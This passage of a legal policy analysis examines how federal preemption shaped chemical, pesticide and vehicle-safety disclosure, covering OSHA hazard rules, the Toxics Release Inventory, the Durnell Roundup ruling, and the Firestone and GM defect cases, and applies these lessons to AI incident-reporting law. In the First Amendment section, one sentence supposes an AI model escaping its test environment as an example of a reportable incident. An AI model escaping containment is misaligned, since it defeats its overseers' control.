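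OSHA estimated that hazard warnings outside manufacturing would prevent about 143,000 cancer deaths over 40 years, along with many other illnesses and injuries. It credited state laws with about 43 percent of all the cases prevented, although the figures in its table of cases work out to 48 percent. Either way, more than half the expected benefit came from the federal extension. For these projections, OSHA assumed that warnings would eventually prevent a fifth of work-related illnesses and injuries from chemicals, and it divided the credit between state and federal law according to what each cost companies.

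OSHA estimated that uniformity would save companies $578 million over the 40 years, in present value, because they would no longer have to follow several state and local laws. That is more than a third of the $1.57 billion that OSHA expected the extended standard to cost them.

The extension took time to reach everyone. OSHA's *Hazard Communication, Extension of Scope* (1988) announced that the rule was in effect outside manufacturing except in construction, where the Third Circuit had put it on hold. As of February 1989, OSHA had not enforced some other provisions in any industry, according to its *Hazard Communication; Final Rule; Technical Amendments; Notice Regarding Enforcement* (1989). The 1970 act displaces state law only where a federal standard is in effect, so states could probably still protect construction workers during the delay. They may not have been able to do the same for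 workers affected by the unenforced provisions, because a standard can be in effect without being enforced.

### The community right-to-know act

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act requires a plant that releases a dangerous chemical to notify state and local officials immediately and follow up in writing. The public can read the written notice, unlike an incident report under SB 53.

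The act also requires employers to send their OSHA data sheets and an inventory of stored chemicals to state and local emergency planners and the fire department. Residents can ask the planners for both. This restored much of what New Jersey's firefighters had lost in *Hughey*. The duty applies to any employer that must keep data sheets under OSHA's rules, so OSHA's 1987 extension also increased disclosure to communities.

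Congress made the act a floor. Under its savings clause, printed in the US Code's *Relationship to other law* (2021), nothing in the act shall "preempt any State or local law". The federal requirements are "intended to be minimum standards", according to EPA's *Can state and local laws supersede EPCRA?*. The clause makes one exception, for data sheets. If a state law passed after August 1, 1985 requires companies to submit them, they must match the federal ones in content and form. Officials everywhere therefore get the same basic document, and states can still ask for other information.

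The best-known part of the act is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals that plants release each year. The table compares it with OSHA's standard.

| Disclosure question | OSHA standard | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Chemical makers, importers and employers | Plants in listed industries with at least ten employees |
| What triggers a report? | A hazardous chemical in the workplace | Making or using more than a set amount of a listed chemical |
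| How soon? | Data sheets come with the chemical | Once a year |
| In what detail? | Ingredients, hazards and precautions | Pounds released to air, water and land |
| Who may see it? | Workers and their representatives | Anyone |
| Who can enforce the duty? | OSHA, or a state with an approved plan | The EPA, and private citizens through lawsuits |
| Can a state ask for more? | Only through an approved plan | Yes |

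### The first inventory and the later fall in releases

The first reports showed that factories had put about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, a total nobody had been able to calculate before. Some companies reacted before the national figures came out. In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. Over the following decade, reported releases of chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by nearly half.

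Factors other than disclosure also contributed to the fall in reported releases. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary program that asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals. Some plants switched to chemicals that were not on the list or sent production elsewhere. Others changed how they calculated their releases. The law lets plants estimate these amounts, so a plant that replaced a rough formula with a better one might report 70,000 pounds instead of 100,000 without releasing any less.

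These causes are hard to separate because the inventory, unlike the state breach notification laws, began everywhere at once. Researchers cannot compare states with and without it, and no comparable figures exist for earlier years. Monsanto's pledge is good evidence that disclosure changed some companies' behavior, but nobody can say with confidence how much of the national decline disclosure caused.

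### What New Jersey and Massachusetts added

The federal inventory covers what leaves a plant as waste or pollution, but not how much of a chemical the plant used or how much left in its products. New Jersey's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act* (1983) fills that gap with an environmental survey, in which manufacturers report how much of each listed chemical they bring in, use up, ship in products and release. The survey survived *Hughey* because it concerned the environment, and the 1986 act left it in place.

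With those figures, an outsider can check a company's claims. Suppose a plant brings in 10,000 pounds of a solvent, ships 8,000 pounds in products, uses up 500 pounds and reports releasing 200. The federal report would show only the 200 pounds. With the other figures, an outsider can work out that another 1,300 pounds are unaccounted for, which may be in storage or may have escaped.

Massachusetts's 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act requires large users of toxic chemicals to report how much they use and to write plans for using less. Fees from those companies pay for training and research on safer substitutes. A plant can comply without carrying out its plan, but its managers must at least work out what the chemicals cost. New Jersey and Massachusetts didn't have the same freedom to try new kinds of disclosure to private-sector workers, because of the federal ceiling on workplace rules.

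### The 2006 relaxation

In December 2006 the EPA let more plants replace the inventory's detailed Form R with the simpler Form A, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. Before then, a plant could use Form A for most chemicals only if it released, recycled and treated no more than 500 pounds a year in total. The EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* raised that limit to 5,000 pounds, as long as the plant released no more than 2,000 pounds. Some plants could also use Form A for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, if they released none.

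If a plant released 1,500 pounds of a solvent and recycled another 2,500, its neighbors could find out under the old rule how much went into the air and how much into the river. The new rule let them learn only that the total was below the limit.

In 2007, California passed a statute to keep the old thresholds for plants in the state. It could not have done this if the 1986 act had been a ceiling. But the statute applied only in California. An identical plant in Nevada could still file the short form, which gave less detail to families living nearby and to anyone comparing plants across the country.

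Congress reversed the 2006 rule in the Omnibus Appropriations Act of March 2009, which barred the EPA from spending money on the rule and stripped the rule of any "force or effect", according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Form A Eligibility Revisions* explains that the 500-pound limit returned, as did full reports on persistent chemicals. The change took effect that April, in time for reports on 2008 releases, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data*.

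California's law may have made the reversal easier by showing that plants could comply with the old thresholds, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced Congress. Its effect in California is clearer, because residents could still get the detailed figures during the two years when the weaker federal rule applied.

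## Pesticide labels and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

Federal law also limits what states can require on pesticide labels. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide with the EPA and get the agency's approval for the label before selling it. Congress rewrote the act in 1972 and divided authority with the states. A state may regulate the "sale or use" of a registered pesticide, or even ban it, but may not require labeling or packaging "in addition to or different from" what federal law requires. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that those words bar lawsuits over a missing cancer warning on the weed killer Roundup. Congress could use the same words in an AI statute, so it matters how much of the ruling depends on the EPA's approval of each label.

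### What *Bates* left to juries

In the Supreme Court case *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), 29 Texas peanut farmers said a weed killer called Strongarm had severely damaged their crops. The label recommended Strongarm wherever peanuts grow, but the farmers said it stunted plants in the alkaline soil typical of western Texas. Dow added an EPA-approved warning about such soils before the next growing season. An appeals court had dismissed the farmers' claims, reasoning that a verdict against Dow would push the company to change its label.

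The Supreme Court rejected the theory that a verdict counts as a requirement if it merely gives a company a reason to change its label. It defined a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed". Claims about defective design, careless testing or a broken warranty could go ahead because none of them sets a rule for what a label must contain.

Failure-to-warn claims set a standard for the label, but the Court held that FIFRA bars only standards that differ from the federal one. FIFRA forbids the sale of a "misbranded" pesticide, meaning one whose label is false or misleading or lacks a necessary warning. If Texas law imposed an equivalent duty, the farmers could sue for damages, which FIFRA does not offer them. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to compare the two standards.

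The justices also thought lawsuits could improve labels over time. They quoted an earlier ruling that such suits "may aid in the exposure of new dangers associated with pesticides", after which the manufacturer might ask for a more detailed label or the EPA might demand one.

The EPA had never decided whether the pesticide Strongarm was safe for peanuts. Since 1979, it had generally approved labels without checking whether a pesticide worked or would damage crops.

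### How the Court decided *Durnell*

John Durnell of Missouri sued Monsanto in 2019, saying that about 20 years of using Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven Supreme Court justices held that FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, preempted his claim.

Both sides accepted that a jury-enforced duty to warn is a labeling requirement, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion started from that point. Before registering a pesticide, the EPA must determine that its label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change, and can face civil or criminal penalties if it doesn't. The approved label is therefore a federal requirement. Roundup's approved label had no cancer warning,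 and Missouri law would have required one.

Durnell argued that Missouri law required only adequate warnings, as FIFRA does. Kavanaugh answered that Durnell was comparing the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", because the EPA had already decided which warnings were adequate for Roundup. He said *Bates* was different because the EPA had not reviewed Strongarm's effectiveness, whereas it reviews the safety of every pesticide it registers.

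The majority relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 decision about medical devices. The device statute has a nearly identical preemption clause, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve certain devices and their labels before sale. *Riegel* held that this approval imposed federal requirements and therefore blocked lawsuits seeking different safety measures. Kavanaugh saw no reason to treat the EPA's approval differently. Durnell's lawyer had argued that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). Because the majority treated the two reviews alike, a future plaintiff would find it hard to argue that an approval deserves less weight when the agency had little evidence.

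Durnell also worried about regulatory lag, the delay between new evidence of a danger and a new label. Kavanaugh replied that the EPA "does not sit in an information-free silo". Manufacturers must report adverse effects, and the EPA can demand more data, order new wording or cancel a registration. It must also review each pesticide every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to act and challenge its answer in court.

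Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Under FIFRA, registration is only initial evidence of compliance and is not a defense to an offense under the act. Jackson reasoned that an approved label can therefore still be illegal, so approval cannot settle what the law requires. In 1999 the EPA had approved a Roundup label with no warning about leaks. It then fined Monsanto for misbranding because the product could leak or spray onto the user. In Jackson's view, a state suit seeking that leak warning would have enforced the federal rule.

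The majority and Jackson also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning on its own. The majority held that any statement about a product's hazards needs the EPA's approval. Jackson thought that rule covered only immediate hazards such as poisoning, and cited six times the agency had let manufacturers add state cancer warnings without prior approval. One of those manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's parent company.

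Jackson has the better account of *Bates*. Soon afterward, the Court told a lower court to reconsider a claim about a pesticide's safety, which would have been pointless if *Bates* had protected only claims about effectiveness. The majority's argument is stronger on practical grounds, because it is hard to penalize a company for using a label that a regulator has told it to use. The law firm Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup decision* notes that the *Durnell* majority never mentioned the presumption in *Bates* that Congress does not mean to displace state injury suits unless it makes that clear.

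### Whether the warning would have been accurate

A missing warning reduces transparency only if the warning would be true. Since 1991, the EPA has concluded that glyphosate, long the active ingredient in Roundup, is not likely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have reached similar conclusions. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. The agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at ordinary levels of exposure. The EPA reviewed glyphosate again and kept its position, but in 2022 a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on the chemical.

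Under the *Durnell* ruling, preemption depends on what the EPA has decided, whether or not it decided correctly. Durnell's warning would have misinformed buyers if the EPA is right, but federal law keeps accurate information off the label if the agency is wrong.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech separately limits such warnings. California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals it lists as causing cancer, and it listed glyphosate in 2017 because of the international agency's classification. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that requiring companies to give this warning violated the First Amendment. A government can generally make a business disclose facts that are not in serious dispute. The court found that a cancer warning for glyphosate failed that test, even one that mentioned the EPA's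 contrary view.

That ruling did not depend on FIFRA, so it would still limit California if Congress repealed the label clause. The First Amendment binds the federal government too. A requirement to tell a regulator that an AI model escaped its test environment on a certain date should be easier to defend than a requirement to tell customers the model is dangerous, because the escape is a matter of fact. But a requirement to report to a government may still violate the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably done so by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech.

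### Incident reports and the Seresto collar

FIFRA also requires manufacturers to keep reporting unreasonable adverse effects to the EPA after registration. This duty matters more after *Durnell* because it is part of the majority's answer to regulatory lag. *One hundred ninety-nine dead birds*, a review of ecological incident reports, describes such reports as a possible "reality check" on the agency's registration decisions.

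The reports go into the EPA's Incident Data System, along with others from state agencies, poison centers and the public. For years, outsiders could generally see them only by filing a Freedom of Information Act request or reading a summary in a pesticide's periodic review. In July 2023 the EPA posted ten years of data online and promised monthly updates (EPA, 2023). The EPA warns in *About the Incident Data System (IDS)* that it has "limited confidence" in the data. It does not routinely check whether the pesticide caused the harm, and one event can appear several times if several people report it.

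The entries also vary in detail. Some describe what happened, while others are bulk reports that list only the product and how severe the harm was. Bulk reporting keeps the paperwork manageable, but it can leave out the facts an investigator needs.

The EPA registered the Seresto flea and tick collar in March 2012 and received more than 100,000 incident reports about it through 2022, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Determine Whether Seresto Pet Collars Pose an Unreasonable Risk* (2024). By November 2022 the reports covered more than 2,500 pet deaths and nearly 900 incidents involving people.

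These totals do not show how dangerous the collar was. House Oversight Democrats put US sales at nearly 34 million collars, or about one reported death for every 13,600 sold, and some of those pets would have died anyway. But the EPA had reason to look closely. As early as 2015, its staff wrote that Seresto "ranked #1 by a wide margin" for incidents among comparable products, according to Investigate Midwest's *The EPA internally raised concerns about Seresto flea collar for years* (2021). By 2018 the agency expected reports of 50 to 100 deaths every three months, while telling the public that the collar was safe.

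The public learned of the totals from news reports in March 2021. Elanco had bought the collar from Bayer in 2020, and the EPA did not notice until that same March that it had stopped receiving complaints from the company about the collar, the agency's most frequently reported pet product. Investigate Midwest's *Seresto flea collar adverse incidents climb after company submits 11,000 more reports* (2021) found that about 11,000 complaints had gone missing for nearly a year. Elanco said it had been sending paper copies, and it quickly supplied the reports when asked.

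When the EPA finished its review in July 2023, it found that it lacked the details needed to determine the cause of many of the 1,400 deaths reported from 2016 through 2020. It let the collar stay on sale but limited the registration to five years and required warnings about common side effects. It also required the company to report incidents and sales every year so the agency could compare the two. Canada had banned the collar after finding a high rate of harm, according to Investigate Midwest's *A federal watchdog told the EPA to determine whether Seresto pet collars* (2024).

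The inspector general concluded in February 2024 that the EPA still had not shown that the collar was safe for pets. The agency had never done the risk assessments for domestic animals that it had promised for the two active ingredients, and it rejected the inspector general's main recommendation. The two offices still disagreed later that year, according to E&E News' *Watchdog pushes redo of EPA's pet collar review*.

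As Kavanaugh noted, manufacturers must keep the EPA informed, but in this case the agency had years of reports and took eleven years from registration to add the warnings. Journalists and advocates could find out why only because the public could request the agency's records. SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from such requests, so outsiders could not check in the same way whether Cal OES was acting on them.

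### What California collects without changing a label

FIFRA preempts only state requirements for labeling and packaging, so California can collect information about pesticides in other ways. Since 1990, the state has required farms to report all agricultural pesticide use. Growers tell their county agricultural commissioner which product they used, how much, when, and on which crop and square mile of land, and the state publishes the data.

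California also requires doctors to report suspected pesticide illnesses to local health officials within 24 hours. County agricultural commissioners investigate, and state scientists judge how likely it is that the pesticide caused the illness. The state keeps these findings in a database that researchers can use.

Neither program sets labeling requirements, so *Durnell* does not threaten either one. Together they supply information that federal incident data often lack. Use reports show how much of a pesticide people applied, which helps researchers tell whether a product has many reported incidents because it is dangerous or because it is widely used. Illness investigations check whether the pesticide could plausibly have caused the reported illness. The state programs have gaps too, since the use reports leave out most household products and doctors may not recognize a poisoning. But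 California buyers can still benefit from state research into a product even when the state cannot require a warning on its label.

### What the Roundup lawsuits revealed

Lawsuits uncovered information about glyphosate that neither the label nor an incident report would have contained. In 2017, during federal Roundup litigation in California, Monsanto's internal emails and other records became public. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto scientist suggested that company staff could draft parts of a planned paper for outside scientists to edit and sign, and recalled that the company had handled a review published in 2000 the same way.

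That review had found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and regulators and researchers cited it for years. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted it in late 2025, citing doubts about who had written it and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the paper and said the acknowledgments disclosed its role. Regulators also considered many other studies, so the retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Pesticide incident forms do not record who wrote a journal article, but the retraction shows that a lawsuit can correct the scientific record on which regulators rely, even if the correction takes eight years.

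*Durnell* leaves those documents unsealed but makes similar discoveries less likely. A plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before a court will order a company to hand over internal records. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reported that thousands of Roundup suits were pending when the Court ruled. Hjelmaas writes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, an Iowa State University analysis, that the ruling "effectively forecloses the primary theory of liability" in those cases.

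Claims that do not depend on the label remain possible. *Bates* allowed suits over defective design and negligent testing, and it did not apply the label clause to what a sales agent tells a customer in person. A negligent-testing claim might bring out many of the same toxicology records as a failure-to-warn claim. But claims that do not depend on the label may be harder to prove, and the Supreme Court noted in *Bates* that most safety gains for pesticides come from better warnings, not new designs. If fewer cases look winnable, fewer lawyers will pay for the years of work needed to find more documents.

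Jackson's dissent called this effect of lawsuits "information-forcing". The majority noted that a manufacturer can face penalties for hiding important safety information from the EPA. That threat is useful only if someone discovers the omission, and private lawsuits were one way to discover it.

### The same words in an AI statute

The *Durnell* majority expected its reasoning to affect other federal statutes with similar clauses. The law firm Dechert lists over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods among the products affected. No major AI proposal has used FIFRA's exact words. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act, for example, would have barred state laws imposing "new substantive obligations", so a court would have had to interpret that phrase separately.

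If Congress passed an AI law barring states from imposing "requirements for safety documentation or incident reporting in addition to or different from" federal ones, parts of *Durnell* would apply whether or not a federal agency approved anything. Courts would probably still read "requirements" to cover injury suits, although under *Bates* the word need not always cover them. Courts would also count an agency's rules as requirements "under" the statute. Under *Bates*, each new EPA rule on labels can preempt more state law, and an AI regulator could likewise expand preemption without another vote in Congress. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the *Durnell* majority, wrote separately to question whether agency action should be able to preempt state law at all, but no other justice joined that opinion.

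The rest of the ruling depends on federal approval of each label. The EPA had considered whether glyphosate causes cancer and had approved a label without a warning, which Monsanto could not change on its own. The law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) likewise ties the holding to cases where the EPA had decided from the data that a warning was not required. An AI agency that only receives a developer's safety framework makes no comparable decision. A lawsuit claiming that the framework left out a known danger would look more like *Bates*, where the EPA had never examined the claim at issue.

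This table applies the invented clause to four cases. In the last column, the agency approves each model's safety documentation, including its warnings, and the developer cannot change that documentation without permission.

| State action | Agency only receives documents | Agency approves each model's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting rule identical to the federal one, enforced by the state | Survives | Survives |
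| A rule requiring reports of near misses that federal law omits | Preempted | Preempted |
| A suit over a warning missing from the documentation | May survive if federal law has an equivalent duty to warn | Preempted if the agency decided no such warning was needed |
| A suit over a model's unsafe design | Probably survives | Probably survives |

Approval therefore makes the most difference to lawsuits. Of the December 2026 bills, the MONITOR Act is closest to the pesticide system because it would require government approval before a model's release, but it would not preempt stronger state laws. If Congress later added a uniformity clause to such a system, approval could block suits over dangers that emerged after release. Congress could avoid this by stating in the clause that approval does not bar claims based on information the agency never had.

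The near-miss rule fails in both columns because the clause covers incident reporting. FIFRA's clause is narrower, so California can require reports of pesticide use and illness but cannot require a cancer warning on the label. If an AI clause covered only safety documentation, states could still require their own incident reports.

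## Vehicle defects: one federal safety standard and surviving lawsuits

Congress set uniform federal safety standards for cars but still let injured people sue. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard on that aspect only if the two are "identical", according to the text reproduced by Duke University (2021). But under the act's savings clause, published by govinfo, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law behind most injury suits.

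The act's ban on different state standards covers vehicle performance rather than disclosure, so it probably leaves room for state reporting rules. The act has affected disclosure mainly by preserving lawsuits. In two of the worst defect cases since then, those lawsuits uncovered facts that the federal regulator had missed, though settlements often kept such facts secret.

### When a federal standard blocks a suit

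Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously hurt. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. The federal standard at the time required carmakers to fit some form of automatic protection, such as an airbag or a self-fastening belt, in only 10 percent of their new cars.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000, available from FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the savings clause in the federal car safety law did not protect an injury suit against Honda, because the suit obstructed a federal objective. The Department of Transportation had sought a mix of restraint devices so that it could compare them, give makers time to cut costs and avoid a public backlash against airbags. A verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that plan.

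The Supreme Court allowed a similar suit in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in a Mazda minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let Mazda choose either kind of belt for Williamson's seat. This time the department had allowed the choice because it judged that requiring the better belt would cost too much for the benefit, not because it wanted variety. Many safety rules rest on such judgments, and the Court reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to block lawsuits, those rules could never serve as minimums.

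Preemption in these cases therefore depended on why the agency had given carmakers a choice. The government's position in court also mattered, since its lawyers supported preemption in *Geier* and opposed it in *Williamson*. If an AI regulator let developers choose among several safeguards to compare them, a suit over a developer's failure to use a particular one could fail despite a savings clause. The *Geier* majority accepted that Congress could write a clause protecting even suits that conflict with federal aims, but it found no sign that Congress had done so in 1966.

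### Who knew about the Firestone tires

On August 9, 2000, Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, of which about 6.5 million were still in use, mostly on Ford Explorers. The tread could peel off at speed, and some vehicles then rolled over. By January 2001 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had reports linking certain Firestone tires to 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries, according to *Firestone Tire Recall*, a briefing for Congress (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001).

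Firestone had the most complete information. At a September 2000 hearing, Representative Billy Tauzin said the company had received 16 claims for injury or damage in 1992 and about 1,800 in all by the time of the hearing (House Commerce Committee, 2001). He said Firestone had shared none of this with NHTSA, which apparently had not asked. Federal rules did not require companies to routinely report claims or lawsuits.

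Ford's dealers in Saudi Arabia had been complaining to it about tire failures since mid-1997, and one asked in a 1998 letter, "Do we have to have a fatality before any action is taken". According to a 1999 memo, Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about notifying Saudi customers, partly because they thought the US Department of Transportation would then have to be told. Ford replaced the Saudi tires itself. Rothberg and colleagues noted that the reporting rules did not appear to cover defects found in other countries.

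State Farm, the largest American car insurer, warned NHTSA about 21 tire failures by email in July 1998 and about 45 more by phone in 1999. A State Farm spokesman confirmed the contacts to Insurance Journal, and congressional investigators found no sign that the agency had replied. NHTSA counted only 46 reports from 1991 to 1999, for about 47 million tires sold, and thought this too few to justify an investigation. State Farm alone had described 66 failures, so the agency had apparently not counted them all.

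Lawyers and their consultants saw part of the pattern too. In 2001 The New York Times reported that they had known of defects since 1996 without telling NHTSA. Strategic Safety, a consultancy named in the article, replied in The Auto Channel's *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article* (2001) that it had found only about 30 cases by 1998, all of them public lawsuits or complaints that NHTSA already had, and that Ford was a defendant in most of the suits. This is a fair answer to the claim that lawyers kept Ford uninformed, but a weaker one where NHTSA is concerned, because the agency had no system for finding lawsuits in courthouses around the country.

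A February 2000 report on the tires by KHOU, a Houston television station, eventually prompted the investigation. Viewers began calling NHTSA, which opened a formal inquiry on May 2 and suggested a recall three months later. States then used their general consumer protection laws to pursue Firestone and Ford. Firestone agreed in 2001 to pay the states $41.5 million, and Ford agreed in 2002 to pay $51.5 million.

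### What the TREAD Act made carmakers report

Congress responded in fall 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Vehicle and tire makers now send NHTSA early-warning reports every quarter and must report foreign recalls of vehicles similar to those they sell in the United States. The act also raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million.

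The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes the reports that vehicle makers submit. The consumer group Public Citizen, the tire industry and the government fought in court for years over public access to these reports. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected the tire makers' argument that the TREAD Act itself made all the data secret, but NHTSA's rules still keep much of it confidential.

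| Information | What NHTSA receives | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and notices of death or injury | An entry for each | Yes |
| Property damage claims | A count | Yes |
| Warranty claims | A count | No |
| Complaints made to the manufacturer | A count | No |
| Dealers' reports of failures | A count | No |
| Other reports of failures, such as those by company employees | Copies | No |

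The duty to report every death and injury claim closed a large gap, because a company that settles a fatal case in secret must still tell NHTSA about the claim. The public cannot see warranty claims, which are the closest data to near-miss reports. A rise in warranty claims for one part may reveal a defect before it hurts anyone, but only the manufacturer and NHTSA would see it.

### How a Georgia lawsuit exposed the ignition switch

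Automakers were already filing TREAD Act reports when General Motors (GM) began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car whose ignition switch turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM had used the same switch in the Saturn Ion and several other models. Its compensation fund eventually approved claims for 124 deaths.

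NHTSA had plenty of evidence. In September 2003, a Saturn driver complained that bumping the keys had shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles per hour, but a contractor categorized the complaint under headlights. From 2003 through 2013, GM submitted about 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected vehicles and 15,600 other reports of failures.

A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched the complaints on NHTSA's website and found five about Cobalts switching off while moving. In February 2007, the trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped out of position and kept the airbags from inflating. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report that June, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it recorded the finding.

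That November, an NHTSA panel rejected a proposal to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion. The proposal listed four deaths and 29 crashes. Staff later said the panel had blamed unbuckled seat belts and the cars leaving the road, but nobody had written down the reason. A senior official thought the case looked like "one we want to jump on". The panel asked for the issue to be monitored, and the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and was not replaced.

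Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM. The company's investigators had long been puzzled that crash data differed sharply between Cobalts built before and after the 2008 model year, since all of them supposedly had the same switch. An expert working for the parents compared switches from different years, X-raying them according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, and found that they differed. A GM engineer had approved a stronger version in April 2006 but kept the old part number. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the engineer later denied the change under oath and that GM's outside lawyers called the expert's discovery a "bombshell".

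Valukas (2014), a lawyer GM had hired to investigate the delay, told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that GM's staff finally understood the change in 2013 because of the expert's work. He said the company then took another ten months to begin the recall. GM paid NHTSA a $35 million penalty in 2014 for reporting the defect late, and in 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case.

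The lawsuit gave the Meltons' lawyers a reason to take the part apart and the power to question its designer under oath. A quarterly report would probably not have revealed the redesign, since GM's own investigators did not know about it. But NHTSA did not need to know about the redesign to act. It had enough evidence to open an investigation in 2007, three years before Melton died and six years before the lawsuit uncovered the redesign.

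### How NHTSA used its database

The inspector general's 2015 audit found that NHTSA was receiving far more information than it could use. One employee screened about 330 consumer complaints a day, often in seconds and while doing other work, and set aside roughly 90 percent of them. In 2012 GM started sending files in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Before the recall, staff reviewed one of the 13 reports from that period that may have involved the ignition switch. NHTSA now also collects crash reports on automated cars.

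NHTSA's statistical work was also weak. To spot a defect, analysts need to know how many complaints to expect about a vehicle without one, because some models will draw an unusual number of complaints in a quarter by chance. NHTSA often had no such baseline. Some of the staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no background in statistics.

Manufacturers also had a lot of freedom in how they reported. They sorted failures into 24 broad categories, although a typical vehicle may have more than 15,000 parts. An airbag component inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or electrical systems. NHTSA staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid categorizing an incident as a fire. The agency had the power to inspect company records but had never used it to check these reports, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system".

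One manufacturer failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims to NHTSA. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA employees asked the company about inconsistencies, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. The auditors did not name the company, but the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies it as Honda. NHTSA fined Honda $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report those claims and other early-warning data.

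Even with these failures, a national database of defect reports has an advantage over 50 separate state ones. A state agency would have seen only a few of the Cobalt crashes, and the trooper in Wisconsin made the connection by searching national complaints. A national database is valuable even when the agency that runs it neglects it, provided other people can search it. But the audit is evidence against relying on the regulator alone. If a law had ended lawsuits in exchange for the TREAD Act's reports, it would have removed the route by which the switch defect finally came to light.

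### What settlements kept secret

Lawsuits often hid information as well. CBS News' *Hush Money?* reported that plaintiffs had filed nearly 200 suits over Firestone tires since 1992, but that protective orders and settlements kept almost everything the lawyers had learned out of public view. A protective order limits what the parties may do with documents they exchange before trial. Sealed Firestone data showed that customers had returned more than 1,400 tires from a North Carolina plant in 1992 because of known or suspected belt separations.

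Daniel Van Etten, a 19-year-old college student, died in 1997 when the tread came off a tire made at that plant. *Secret settlements* (Gauthier, 2000) describes how the family's lawyer, Rowe Brogdon, had to accept a strict protective order to get Firestone's documents. A Firestone lawyer once stood outside the room while Brogdon read them. The family settled in September 1999, a week before trial, and Brogdon had to return the documents and the tire. A federal judge in Georgia ordered the records unsealed a year later, after the recall.

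Secrecy persists partly because it can suit both sides. Keith Bradsher, who covered the car industry for The New York Times, said in Frontline's *Keith Bradsher* that clients can get more money, and their lawyers a larger fee, by agreeing to seal documents. Lorna Schofield, a corporate lawyer who led a bar association task force on the subject, told CBS that civil litigation exists to compensate injured people and is "not designed to publicize all the ills in our society". Brogdon thought some of the documents were real trade secrets and others merely incriminating. But fighting over each one could take years without helping the client.

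Lawyers can sometimes share what they find despite a protective order. In another Firestone case, a Texas judge let the plaintiff's lawyer share company documents with lawyers in similar suits, according to Time (2001). Texas also has an unusually broad rule, adopted in 1990, that requires courts to weigh public safety before sealing records and lets outsiders challenge the decision even after a case ends. In 2000, two senators proposed a similar test for federal courts, but Congress did not enact it.

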